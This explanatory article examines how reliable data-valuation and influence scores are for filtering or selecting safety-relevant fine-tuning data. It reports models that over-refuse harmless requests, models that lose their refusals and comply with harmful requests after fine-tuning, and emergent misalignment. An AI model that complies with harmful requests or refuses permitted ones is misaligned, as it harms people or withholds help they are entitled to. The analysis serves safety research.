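# How reliable data-importance scores are for choosing safety-relevant fine-tuning examples

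## What data-importance scores measure and what reliability means

A data-importance score estimates how much one training example changes a model, or how much the example is worth for some purpose. Developers score every example in a candidate pool, the full set from which they will choose their training data, and then sort the pool by score. The idea is older than language models. Chen and Fan, in *Evaluation Metrics for Data Valuation Methods*, trace it to Cook's distance, a statistic for how far a fitted regression shifts when one observation is removed. Pools now contain up to nearly a million conversations, and the examples chosen may affect whether a chatbot refuses to help someone build a weapon.

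### Fine-tuning, refusal and harmless data

Supervised fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant, or adapts an existing assistant to new work. Each example z pairs a prompt x with a response y, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make that response more probable. The quantity that training lowers is the loss, here an average over the N tokens (words or pieces of words) of the response:

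ℓ(z; θ) = −(1/N) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) lists the slope of this loss for every parameter, and a training step moves the parameters a little way downhill.

Refusals are ordinary examples in this scheme, with a harmful request as the prompt and a polite no as the response. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, used a typical pool of roughly 300,000 pairs that mixed refusals with general conversation, mathematics and code. The loss is computed the same way for refusals as for other examples, so a score for general usefulness ranks them against poems and Python functions. Many developers have no refusals in their data. They fine-tune a chat model that its maker has already trained to refuse, and the model keeps refusing only if the effect of that earlier training survives. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your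 Safe Data?*, recreated this situation by deleting refusals from two public instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly, before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. This is probably because all of a model's tasks share the same parameters. A training step on a cheerful, numbered answer about cooking makes that answer more probable, but it also changes how the model responds to a request for a bomb recipe. If the step overlaps with the update that would teach the model to give the bomb recipe, the cooking example makes the recipe more likely. He et al. got their most informative gradients from the first ten tokens of each response, where a model starts either answering or declining. This fits the idea that harmless data mostly teaches a model to start answering. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Follow the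 Gradient* that a filter should measure how an example changes the model, because the text contains nothing for a toxicity filter to detect.

Researchers usually express the damage as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, often adversarially worded, with which a model complies. The rate depends a good deal on how they count compliance. After He et al. fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 openly harmful examples, the attack success rate was 95.3% when they counted every response without refusal keywords, but 65.8% when they counted only responses that a GPT-3.5 judge found to give real harmful help.

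A model can also over-refuse, which means refusing harmless requests that look sensitive, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Zeng and colleagues measure over-refusal separately from refusal of harmful requests, because a choice of data can improve one and worsen the other. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow flawed data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

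### The scores and their formulas

The most direct way to find out what an example does is to remove it, retrain and compare. With D for the training set and V for any measure of the trained model's performance, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, write this leave-one-out effect as

LOO(i) = V(D) − V(D ∖ {i})

The performance measure V can be accuracy or the refusal rate on a list of harmful requests. Ghorbani and Zou state explicitly that an example has value only relative to V, the learning algorithm and the rest of the data. Leave-one-out scores, which measure how V changes when one example is removed, require one retraining per example. They can also undervalue duplicates. Suppose a model can learn to refuse from either of two near-identical refusals. Removing one changes nothing, so both score zero, even though the model would not learn to refuse if both were removed.

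Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed as the remedy, averages an example's contribution over all subsets S of the other examples:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|), summed over every S ⊆ D ∖ {i}

Here n is the number of examples and C(n−1, |S|) counts the subsets of the same size as S, so every size carries equal weight. Each of the twin refusals contributes 1 when the other is absent and 0 when it is present, so each gets ½. The formula follows from a few fairness conditions. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large pool, because the number of subsets doubles with each added example. Ghorbani and Zou sample instead. They shuffle the data, add examples one at a time, record the gain from each, stop once the gains become negligible, and repeat with a new shuffle.

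Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, work out how the trained parameters would shift if one example's weight in the loss changed by a tiny amount, and then treat removal as a weight change of −1/n. The predicted rise in loss on a target example z′ after the removal of z is

(1/n) ∇ℓ(z′; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

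A positive value means that z helped the model produce z′. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes the loss's curvature. Its inverse accounts for how much the rest of the data resists a change in the parameters. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, that resistance is weak, so a single example can move the parameters a long way. For a large language model, H is far too big to invert, so researchers approximate it, often with EK-FAC, which breaks the matrix into small factors layer by layer. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks rarely reach one.

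Gradient similarity drops the curvature altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, arrived at it from a different direction, by following the loss on a target example through training. One step on z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z; θ), and the loss on z′ changes by approximately

−η ⟨∇ℓ(z′; θ), ∇ℓ(z; θ)⟩

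where the angle brackets stand for a dot product. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a positive dot product means that the step reduces the loss on the target, and a negative one means the opposite. Summing over several saved checkpoints of the model gives the full score, known as TracIn. If the target is a harmful request with a compliant answer, then a high score picks out a training example that makes compliance more likely.

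Later authors adjusted the formula for language models. The gradient of a long response averages over many tokens and comes out small, so the plain dot product favours short examples. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, therefore use the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ignores their size. For safety, He and colleagues use a difference:

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

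where g(z) is the normalised gradient of the candidate, g_harm is the average gradient of harmful requests with compliant answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. Subtracting the second term cancels whatever the compliant and the safe versions have in common, including the topic.

Other scores use the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers produce while it processes a text. He and colleagues take the final hidden state h(z) at the last token of a response and compute its cosine similarity with h(z′) for each harmful target example. A probe does something similar with a learned direction. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had a model write responses that strongly showed a given behaviour and responses that strongly lacked it, and trained a simple classifier to separate the two sets by their activations.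 The score of a training document x is then

s(x) = ŵᵀ(h(x) − μ)

where ŵ is the classifier's direction scaled to length one, h(x) is the document's average activation and μ is the average over all documents. They also tried a variant that compares how fine-tuning shifted the activations on a training document with how it shifted them on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

Difficulty scores need no target set. The simplest is the training loss ℓ itself, on the reasoning that a model has most to learn from what it predicts badly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, refine this into instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, which divides the loss on an answer given its instruction by the loss on the same answer alone:

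IFD = ℓ(answer | instruction) / ℓ(answer)

They keep examples with high ratios, where the instruction gives the model little help, and discard any above 1 as probable mismatches. This could remove examples that matter for safety. Suppose a stock refusal has a loss of 1.2 on its own and 0.3 after a harmful request (the numbers are invented). Its IFD is 0.25, so a developer who keeps only high ratios would discard it. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) defines the same ratio with perplexity, the exponential of the loss. The perplexity version depends on the difference between the two losses rather than their ratio, so the two versions can rank the same examples differently.

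Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed two more difficulty scores for image classifiers. GraNd is the expected length of an example's gradient, E‖∇ℓ(z; θ)‖, averaged over models trained from different random starts. EL2N is the expected length of the error, E‖p(x) − y‖, where p(x) is the predicted class probabilities and y is the correct label. Paul and colleagues prove that the gradient's length sets an upper bound on how much an example can affect the learning of any other example in one step. This bound is weak evidence of the actual effect, since large gradients can cancel out. GraNd also ignores the gradient's direction, so an example that strengthens refusal can have the same score as one that undermines it.

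The last family of scores rates the text itself. A rating may come from people, a trained classifier or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades each example against a written rubric. For an LLM judge, score(z) = J(x, y; rubric), where J is the judge's grade. Zeng and colleagues list clarity, completeness, grammar and policy compliance as typical rubric criteria, while Rosser and Lee had Gemini 3 Flash grade documents from −5 to +5 for a specific behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) ranked examples by the probability that WildGuard, a classifier for harmful prompts and responses, assigned to the harmful label.

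| Score | What the developer needs | Target set | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One retraining per example | Yes, through V | Effect of training |
| Data Shapley | Many retrainings on subsets | Yes, through V | Effect, averaged over subsets |
| Influence function | Trained model, gradients, curvature | Yes | Estimated effect of removal |
| Gradient similarity | Model checkpoints, gradients | Yes | Estimated effect of single training steps |
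| Representation similarity, probe | Activations, contrasting examples for a probe | Yes | Content, as the model encodes it |
| Loss, IFD | The model's token probabilities | No | Difficulty for that model |
| GraNd, EL2N | Several short training runs | No | Limit or proxy for the size of an effect, without direction |
| Quality rating, LLM judge | The text and a rubric | No, the rubric takes its place | Content |

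The distinction between measuring effect and measuring content is less clear than the table suggests. *Concept Influence* shows that simple probe scores are first-order approximations of a kind of influence function that targets a concept inside the model. Rosser and Lee told their judge to ignore a document's topic and look for habits of response that might indirectly encourage the behaviour, so the judge was in effect guessing the document's effect from the text alone. Such a guess may well be good, and a gradient score can be a poor estimate of the effect it stands for, so how a score is derived does not settle how far to trust it.

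### What developers use the rankings for

Removing harmful training examples is the use of these scores most directly relevant to safety. A developer scores the pool against examples of unwanted behaviour, deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains on the rest. Reddy and colleagues did this with Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples, and deleted the 20% whose gradients aligned most closely with unsafe responses. They dropped the curvature correction because they needed only to rank the examples, not to estimate the size of their effects. A false positive usually means losing one harmless conversation out of many. Losing a refusal is worse, and refusals are easy to delete by mistake because they share their prompts with the examples the developer wants to remove.

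Keeping only a small useful subset is more drastic. Xia and colleagues kept the top 5% of about 270,000 examples, ranked against a handful of target examples for each skill. This ranking doesn't reward qualities missing from the target set, so if the target set consists of reasoning questions, refusals get no credit for being refusals. Zeng and colleagues describe selection as changing the weights in the training objective, Σ w(i) ℓ(zᵢ; θ), with a weight of zero for every rejected example. They then show, for a single training step, that two selections with the same task performance can still affect refusal differently, because task performance constrains only part of the update. A developer who checks only accuracy on the target skill would miss this difference.

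Tracing a behaviour to its source starts from the finished model and looks for the training data that caused it. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a case in which OLMo 2 7B learned, during training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. Filtering out the data that a probe identified as responsible and then retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. Someone tracing a behaviour draws conclusions from the first few dozen examples in the ranking, so errors at the top can invalidate those conclusions, while errors far down do no harm.

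So a score can work for one of these jobs and fail at another. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has separate benchmark tasks for selecting data, filtering toxic examples and tracing facts, and no method came first on all of them.

### Three tests of reliability

Retraining a model without certain examples measures the effect that a score is supposed to estimate. Koh and Liang picked a handwritten digit that their simple linear classifier had misclassified and took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it. They removed each image in turn, retrained, and found that the actual change in loss closely matched the prediction. With language models, researchers save compute by training on many random subsets and correlating the predicted results with the real ones. Jiao and colleagues note that even this takes hundreds of retrainings. Random initialisation and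 ordering also make two runs on identical data differ, and the effect of one example among thousands can easily be smaller than that difference.

Detection tests start with examples that researchers already consider responsible and measure how high the score ranks them. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen responsible example scores above a randomly chosen example that is not responsible. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Recall is the share of responsible examples ranked above a chosen cut-off, or |M ∩ T| / |M|, where M is the set of responsible examples and T is the set of all examples above the cut-off.

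When unsafe data is rare, a score can have a high AUC and still rank many benign examples above the unsafe ones. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 benign ones. An AUC of 0.95 would then mean that, on average, about 500 benign examples rank above each unsafe one. When they added refusals of toxic requests to the benign data, the attribution methods performed substantially worse.

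Studies also differ in what they count as "responsible" data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a second model without the suspect data and confirmed that the learned property was missing. In many detection tests, researchers skip that step and count every harmful-looking text as responsible.

In the third test, researchers remove or keep the examples that the score selects, retrain the model, and measure its behaviour by attack success or over-refusal. They compare the result with a random control, which is a model retrained after removing or keeping the same number of randomly chosen examples. When the test removes useful data, Chen and Fan require performance to fall faster than under random removal at most of the cut-offs. If it removes harmful data instead, the harmful behaviour should fall faster than under random removal.

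It is important to compare the results with a control in which examples are removed at random. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations, which produced misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. Removing half of the mixture by EK-FAC score lowered the rate to 12.15%, but removing a random half also lowered it, to 13.94%. Repetition matters too, and Paulo and colleagues retrained 12 times for each condition, with different initialisations and data orders. This test measures the effect of the selected set as a whole, so it cannot be used to grade individual examples.

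### One ranking, different verdicts

The tests can give different results, as in this invented case. A model trained on the six examples below complies with 40% of harmful requests. The last column shows how many percentage points that rate falls when the model is retrained without that row's example.

| Rank | Example | Score | Harmful text? | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives instructions for a weapon | 0.9 | Yes | 2 |
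| 2 | Writes a phishing email | 0.8 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Lists ten garden tools | 0.6 | No | 11 |
| 4 | Solves a word problem | 0.4 | No | 8 |
| 5 | Refuses to write malware | 0.2 | No | −10 |
| 6 | Writes a poem about rain | 0.1 | No | 0 |

The score detects harmful text perfectly. Both harmful examples rank above all four harmless ones, so the AUC is 1, and a cut after the second place has a recall of 100%. If the effects simply add up, removing those two examples and retraining lowers attack success by 3 points, from 40% to 37%. The six effects average 2 points each, so removing two examples at random lowers it to 36% on average. The score does worse than random selection because most of the damage came from harmless examples, the garden tools and the word problem. Agreement with retraining falls between these two results, with a rank correlation of 0.49 between the scores and the effects,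 where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

The same ranking can look reliable or unreliable depending on which effect it is judged against. Suppose the weapon instructions and the phishing email teach the model the same lesson, either one is enough, and the other four examples do nothing. Removing any single example leaves attack success at 40%, so all six leave-one-out effects are zero and the scores match none of them. But removing the top two together lowers the rate to, say, 15%, and a randomly chosen pair has only a 1-in-15 chance of doing the same.

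Real experiments produce similar conflicts. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, Paulo and colleagues found that WildGuard identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, against 0.9171 for EK-FAC, but filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. In Rosser and Lee's financial mixture, EK-FAC caught 70.8% of the bad advice and the activation-shift score caught 67.6%, but the retrained model gave misaligned answers 12.15% of the time with EK-FAC and 6.14% with the activation-shift score. A plausible explanation from Paulo and colleagues is that harmful examples differ widely in how much misalignment they cause, so which ones a filter catches matters more than how many.

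## What the mathematics of the scores guarantees

Influence functions provably approximate the effect of retraining without one example, and Data Shapley is provably the only way to divide credit that satisfies a particular list of fairness conditions. But these proofs depend on assumptions, and fine-tuning a language model violates several of them. The proofs also concern the value of single examples, while developers use the scores to choose thousands at a time.

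### Deriving the influence function

Write J(θ) for the average loss over n training examples, and θ* for the parameters that minimise it. The derivation that Bae, Ng and colleagues give in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) starts by taking a little weight ε away from one example z:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) − ε ℓ(z; θ)

With ε = 0 this is the original training problem. With ε = 1/n the loss on z drops out of the average altogether, so θ(1/n) is the model retrained without z. At the minimum the slope is zero:

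∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 that gives

H (dθ/dε) − ∇ℓ(z; θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian of J. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives the rate at which the parameters move as z loses weight:

dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

The last step assumes that the parameters keep moving at this rate until ε = 1/n. Removing z then shifts them by (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*). The dot product of this shift with the gradient of the loss on a target example z′ is the predicted rise in that loss, which is the influence function given earlier.

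A simple model shows how accurate the approximation can be. Suppose the model is a single number θ and the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)². The best value, θ*, is the average of the data, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing z shifts the average by (θ* − z)/n, while the true shift is (θ* − z)/(n − 1). The prediction is therefore 10% too small with 10 examples and 0.01% too small with 10,000.

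Leaving out the inverse Hessian can make harmful training examples look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then recomputed the scores without the Hessian. Every training image of a 7 now appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, because pixel values are never negative, so no two images can have a negative dot product. Under the full formula, many of those 7s were harmful. Gradient similarity also leaves out the Hessian, so it is open to the same kind of mistake.

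### The assumptions that fine-tuning breaks

Koh and Liang assume that the loss is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. The formula works well for logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, which meets these conditions, but fine-tuning violates them.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. But developers usually fine-tune for only a few passes over the data and often stop while the loss is still falling.

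The formula also needs curvature in every direction, or H has no inverse. A model with 7 billion parameters has far more parameters than a fine-tuning set has examples, so its parameters can usually move in some directions without changing the training loss. In a direction with curvature c, the inverse multiplies the product of the two gradients by 1/c. If c is 0.001, the product is multiplied by 1,000. If c is negative, the sign flips, and a helpful example appears harmful. If c is zero, the formula is undefined, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out.

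The third assumption, that the change is small, is reasonable for one example among thousands but much less so for pruning. Reddy and colleagues deleted a fifth of their pool, and Xia and colleagues discarded 95% of theirs. In the averaging model above, adding up the scores of the deleted examples would predict 80% of the true shift in the first case and 5% in the second. The error in that model is the same factor for every example, so it doesn't change the ranking, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

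### What the usual repairs estimate instead

Researchers make the matrix invertible in two steps. First, they replace the Hessian H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, an approximation that has no negative curvature if the loss is convex in the model's outputs. Then they add damping, a constant λ added to the curvature in every direction, so the score uses (G + λI)⁻¹. With damping of 0.1, a direction with curvature 0.001 gets a multiplier of about 10 instead of 1,000. As λ grows, curvature affects the scores less, and the ranking approaches that of plain gradient similarity.

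These repairs change what the score estimates. Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts and measured each on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. Two of the parts are approximation errors, one from treating a curve as a straight line and the other from solving the matrix equation only approximately. For most networks, these errors were at most a tenth the size of the rest of the mismatch, which arises because the score and the retraining measure different things.

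Leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch, while an influence function describes a small movement away from the finished model. Both lead to the same parameters if the loss has a single minimum, but a neural network's loss has many, and the one training reaches depends on where it starts. Damping adds another difference because it is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the finished parameters. If early stopping ended the original training short of a minimum, much of the change on retraining is also the effect of more training. Koh and Liang avoided the difference in starting point when they tested a small neural network. They removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps.

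The repaired score turns out to be a good estimate of how the parameters respond, as ε grows from zero, in this problem:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

θˢ is the finished model's parameters, whether or not they are at a minimum, and f is the model's output. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on each training example has moved. In a language model, it compares the old and new probabilities of each token. The goal is to make the model worse at z while changing its other outputs and its weights as little as possible. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With G in place of H, the damped formula gives the exact rate of change for this problem at ε = 0, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for large models for that reason.

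Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is useful in its own right, for example for finding mislabelled data, and that the effect of extra training is only a nuisance. This argument is fair for tracing a bad answer to its source, but weaker for pruning data, because after pruning, the original chat model is fine-tuned again. Suppose that fine-tuning on thousands of harmless lists has gradually removed a model's refusals. A model retrained without the lists starts with its refusals intact and may keep them. The PBRF starts from the model that has already lost them, and its penalties hold the model near that point. The PBRF and retraining could therefore rank the lists quite differently.

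Engineering shortcuts also cause some disagreement between scores. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of applying nearly the same curvature approximation, using 16 pairs of test sentences for each of four grammatical phenomena. The two methods that compress every gradient produced rankings that correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.97. The third method simplifies only the gradients of the test sentences, and its rankings correlated with the others at 0.20 to 0.75. Its top ten results were still nearly as relevant, at most 6 percentage points behind those of the best method.

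### Noise in the leave-one-out effect

Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would have a blurry target. Sindlinger and colleagues list its sensitivity to randomness in retraining among the theoretical objections to influence functions. The size of the problem is easy to work out. Let σ be the standard deviation of the attack success rate between runs on identical data, and δ the true average effect of removing z. If a researcher trains R models with z and R without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R). For δ to be at least two standard errors, the researcher needs

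R ≥ 8σ²/δ²

The effect of removing a large group of examples is much easier to measure than the effect of removing one. Suppose that the rate varies by 1 percentage point between runs and that removing one example changes it by 0.01 points (both numbers are invented). Measuring that effect would take 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. If removing a group of 500 examples changes the rate by 5 points, one run with the group and one without it are enough.

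### Why single-example scores need not add up

The effect of removing two examples a and b together is

LOO(a) + LOO(b) + [V(D∖a) + V(D∖b) − V(D) − V(D∖{a, b})]

The term in square brackets is the interaction between a and b. It is positive when they are substitutes, so removing both does more harm than the separate removals suggest. It is negative when each is useless without the other. Adding up single-example scores leaves out this term. A group of thousands of examples has millions of pairs, plus interactions among three or more examples.

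A case with three training examples shows what can go wrong. Either x1 or x2 is enough to teach a common skill worth 0.6, and having both adds no further value. The third example, y, teaches a rare refusal worth 0.2.

| Training set | Performance V |
|---|---|
| x1 alone, x2 alone, or both | 0.6 |
| y alone | 0.2 |
| x1 and y, or x2 and y | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.8 |

Since x1 and x2 can replace each other, their leave-one-out scores are both 0, while y scores 0.2. A developer who deletes every example that scores 0 keeps only y, the refusal, and loses the common skill.

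Data Shapley averages each example's contribution over all the orders in which the three examples could be added. In half of the orders, x1 comes before x2 and contributes 0.6. In the other half it contributes nothing, so its value is 0.3. By the same reasoning, x2 also has a value of 0.3. The refusal contributes 0.2 in every order, so its value is 0.2. The values add up to 0.8, the performance of the full set, as the fairness conditions require.

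Now suppose the developer can keep two examples. The top two by Shapley value are x1 and x2, which together yield 0.6. This is the worst pair available, and it leaves out y, the refusal. Pairing y with either x1 or x2 yields 0.8, so a random pair yields (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.73, on average. Leave-one-out ranks y first, so its top two are y and one of the others, which yield 0.8. But if the developer can keep only one example, selecting by leave-one-out yields 0.2, while selecting by Shapley value yields 0.6.

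The ranking depends on how many substitutes each example has. If k examples teach the same skill and any one is enough, each gets 1/k of the skill's value. With four examples teaching the common skill instead of two, each would be worth 0.15, and the refusal would rank first. But ten interchangeable refusals would get only 0.02 each, a tenth of the 0.2. A rule that deletes the lowest-ranked examples could then remove all ten, although keeping any one would have preserved the behaviour. The 0.2 is small partly because V averages over a test in which few prompts call for a refusal.

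### When Data Shapley can be no better than chance

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this failure is not limited to a contrived example. The paper treats selection as a hypothesis test in which a developer must decide which of two candidate subsets, S₁ and S₂, would train the better model. The null hypothesis is V(S₁) ≥ V(S₂), and the alternative is V(S₁) < V(S₂). The developer sees only the Shapley values and may use any decision rule, including a random one.

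Wang and colleagues grade each rule by its lowest probabilities, over every possible V, of accepting a true null hypothesis and of rejecting a false one. They prove that these two probabilities can never add up to more than 1. A coin toss reaches that maximum without using the scores, because both of its probabilities are 0.5.

This is because 20 examples have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, each with its own performance, but only 20 Shapley values. Many different performance functions must therefore produce identical scores. The three examples above would still have values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 if they had nothing in common and their contributions added up. In that case x1 and x2 would yield 0.6 together, either paired with y would yield 0.5, and the top two by Shapley would be the best choice. A rule that uses only the scores cannot distinguish this case from the original one. Wang and colleagues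 extend the result to leave-one-out scores and to Data Banzhaf, a variant of Data Shapley that gives every subset equal weight.

This is a worst-case result, and it covers performance functions that no real training run would produce. It also assumes the developer knows only the scores. In practice, estimating Shapley values usually means training on thousands of subsets, and the developer could look at those results directly.

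Wang and colleagues also identify conditions under which Data Shapley selects the best possible subset. One is that the pool mixes good and bad data, and swapping a bad example for a good one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the training set. If such a pool contains k good examples, the k examples with the highest Shapley values are an optimal choice. A sound pool with some openly harmful examples mixed in might come close to meeting this condition. A mix of refusals and ordinary conversations probably doesn't, because how much another refusal helps depends on how many the training set already has.

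The other condition covers every selection size. Data Shapley is optimal whenever performance has the form

V(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), summed over the examples i in S

where each example has a fixed weight wᵢ and f is an increasing function. Wang and colleagues call these monotonically transformed modular functions. In such a case, an example with a larger weight contributes at least as much as one with a smaller weight in any company, so it gets at least as high a Shapley value. Choosing the top values then also gives the largest total weight, and therefore the best performance. The function f can flatten out, so the result allows for diminishing returns, but only if they affect all examples alike.

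The three-example case can't be written in this form. x2 would need a larger weight than y because x2 alone beats y alone, but it would also need a smaller weight because x1 with y beats x1 with x2. Substitutes like x1 and x2 violate the condition, and fine-tuning pools contain many of them.

The logistic regression experiments in the main text of Wang and colleagues' paper fit the theory. They compared the examples with the highest Shapley scores against 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, the Shapley selection was about as good as an average random subset, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse, but much worse than the best one. When they flipped a large share of the labels, it matched or beat the best random subset. So a successful test on deliberately corrupted data is weak evidence that the score is useful for choosing among sound examples.

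They also propose a check that needs no further training. The developer takes the subsets already used to estimate the Shapley values, fits the closest function of the form above to their performance, and measures how much of the variation it fails to explain. Across 200 versions of each dataset with different amounts of label noise, selection tended to work well when the unexplained share was small, but results ranged unpredictably from good to bad when it was large.

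### NASH: scoring each test example separately

In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) accept the theorem but argue that performance functions in machine learning are not arbitrary. They say overall accuracy mixes many roles, such as different classes or subpopulations, so a single score per example can't show which role the example is good at. Their method, NASH, computes separate Shapley values for each validation example v, using a performance function u_v that equals 1 if the model gets v right and 0 if it doesn't.

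These small functions are much easier to predict. Tian and colleagues assume that each training example either sometimes helps with v and never hurts, or sometimes hurts and never helps. They find few violations in practice. Under this assumption, they prove that whether a subset's Shapley values for v add up to more than some threshold predicts, with high probability, whether the model will get v right. In one case they work out, with 400 examples chosen from 2,000, the prediction fails with probability 0.0036.

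The next step is to combine the separate values. Taking their average would simply reproduce ordinary Data Shapley. NASH instead passes each sum through a curve that flattens out, and chooses the set M that maximises

Σᵥ −exp(−λ Σ φᵢ(u_v)), where the inner sum runs over the examples i in M

Once the chosen examples cover a validation case well, further examples that help with the same case add little to the total. The algorithm builds M one example at a time, always adding the one that raises the total most.

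In the three-example case, NASH can select the refusal example, y. Suppose that V is the share of correct answers on ten prompts, of which six need the common skill, two call for a refusal, and two can't be answered correctly with any of the training examples. x1 and x2 each have a value of ½ on every skill prompt, and y has a value of 1 on every refusal prompt. With λ = 2, the algorithm first takes x1 (or x2, which ties with it), for a gain of 3.79 against 1.73 for y. In the second round x2 would add only 1.40, less than y's 1.73, so the algorithm takes y and V reaches 0.8. With λ = 1, however, x2 would add 1.43 and y only 1.26, so y would be left out again. In this example, λ has to be above 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, for NASH to select y. Tian and colleagues report that NASH is not sensitive to λ in their experiments, but those experiments measured overall performance, to which a rare behaviour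 contributes little.

The extra computation is small, because the training runs needed for ordinary Data Shapley already show which validation examples each model gets right. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples using 5,000 validation examples took about 53 seconds. When all the Shapley values are non-negative, choosing examples one at a time is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value of the NASH objective. The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the trained model.

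Tian and colleagues tested NASH with simple models on tabular data and with two language models, BERT and Llama 2 7B, on tasks such as classifying film reviews and recognising paraphrases. It beat both random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size they tried, with or without added label noise. These are classification tasks in which each example has one right answer. To use NASH for refusals, a developer would have to include prompts that test refusals in the validation set and decide what counts as a correct response to each one.

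### Design choices that move the ranking

All of these results assume a given performance function V. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, show that a developer has to make several choices about V that the training task does not settle. One is the scale. Any increasing transformation of V ranks models in the same order, but it can change the Shapley values. Another is how to treat very small training sets. Data Shapley averages over subsets of every size, including single examples, and a language model fine-tuned on one example may not be meaningful. One public software package ignores subsets with fewer than five examples by default.

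Either choice can reverse the ranking in the three-example case:

| Performance function | x1 | x2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| V as above | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| V cubed | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.200 |
| V, with single-example sets treated as untrained | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.333 |

The refusal comes last in the first row and first in the other two. The leave-one-out ranking is the same in all three rows because it uses only the full set and the sets with one example missing, and an increasing transformation can't change their order.

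Diehl and Wilson measured such effects on three classification and two regression tasks, varying one choice at a time: the smallest subset that counts, the error measure, or the relative weight of false positives and false negatives. Under a rule that drops the lowest-scoring 10%, between 2% and 5% of all examples were kept under one defensible choice and dropped under another. Data Banzhaf was much more stable than Data Shapley when they changed the treatment of small subsets, to which it gives little weight, but about as unstable under the other changes. They also show that someone who wants particular examples to score well can search through the defensible choices with little extra effort.

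The choice of validation set can also change the rankings, and so can data preparation. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, deleted some of the entries in nine tabular datasets and repaired the gaps in 12 standard ways, such as filling in the column's average. They computed leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf and two approximations of Data Shapley, and the rankings changed between every pair of repair methods. Their illustrated example uses a dataset on contraceptive choice with 30% missing data, and compares deleting the incomplete columns with filling them in by a statistical method. The two Shapley rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Setting ties aside, about a third of all pairs of examples swapped places.

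That figure comes from a single comparison between two very different repairs, so it is not a typical value. The study's significance tests show only that the rankings are related, and don't separate the effect of the repair from the random error in estimating Shapley values. Developers make choices comparable to repairing missing table entries when they prepare conversations for fine-tuning by shortening long exchanges, removing near-duplicates or changing the system prompt. Naggita and LaChance did not test language models, so it is still unknown how far those choices change a ranking of refusals.

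## Tests in which the responsible examples are known

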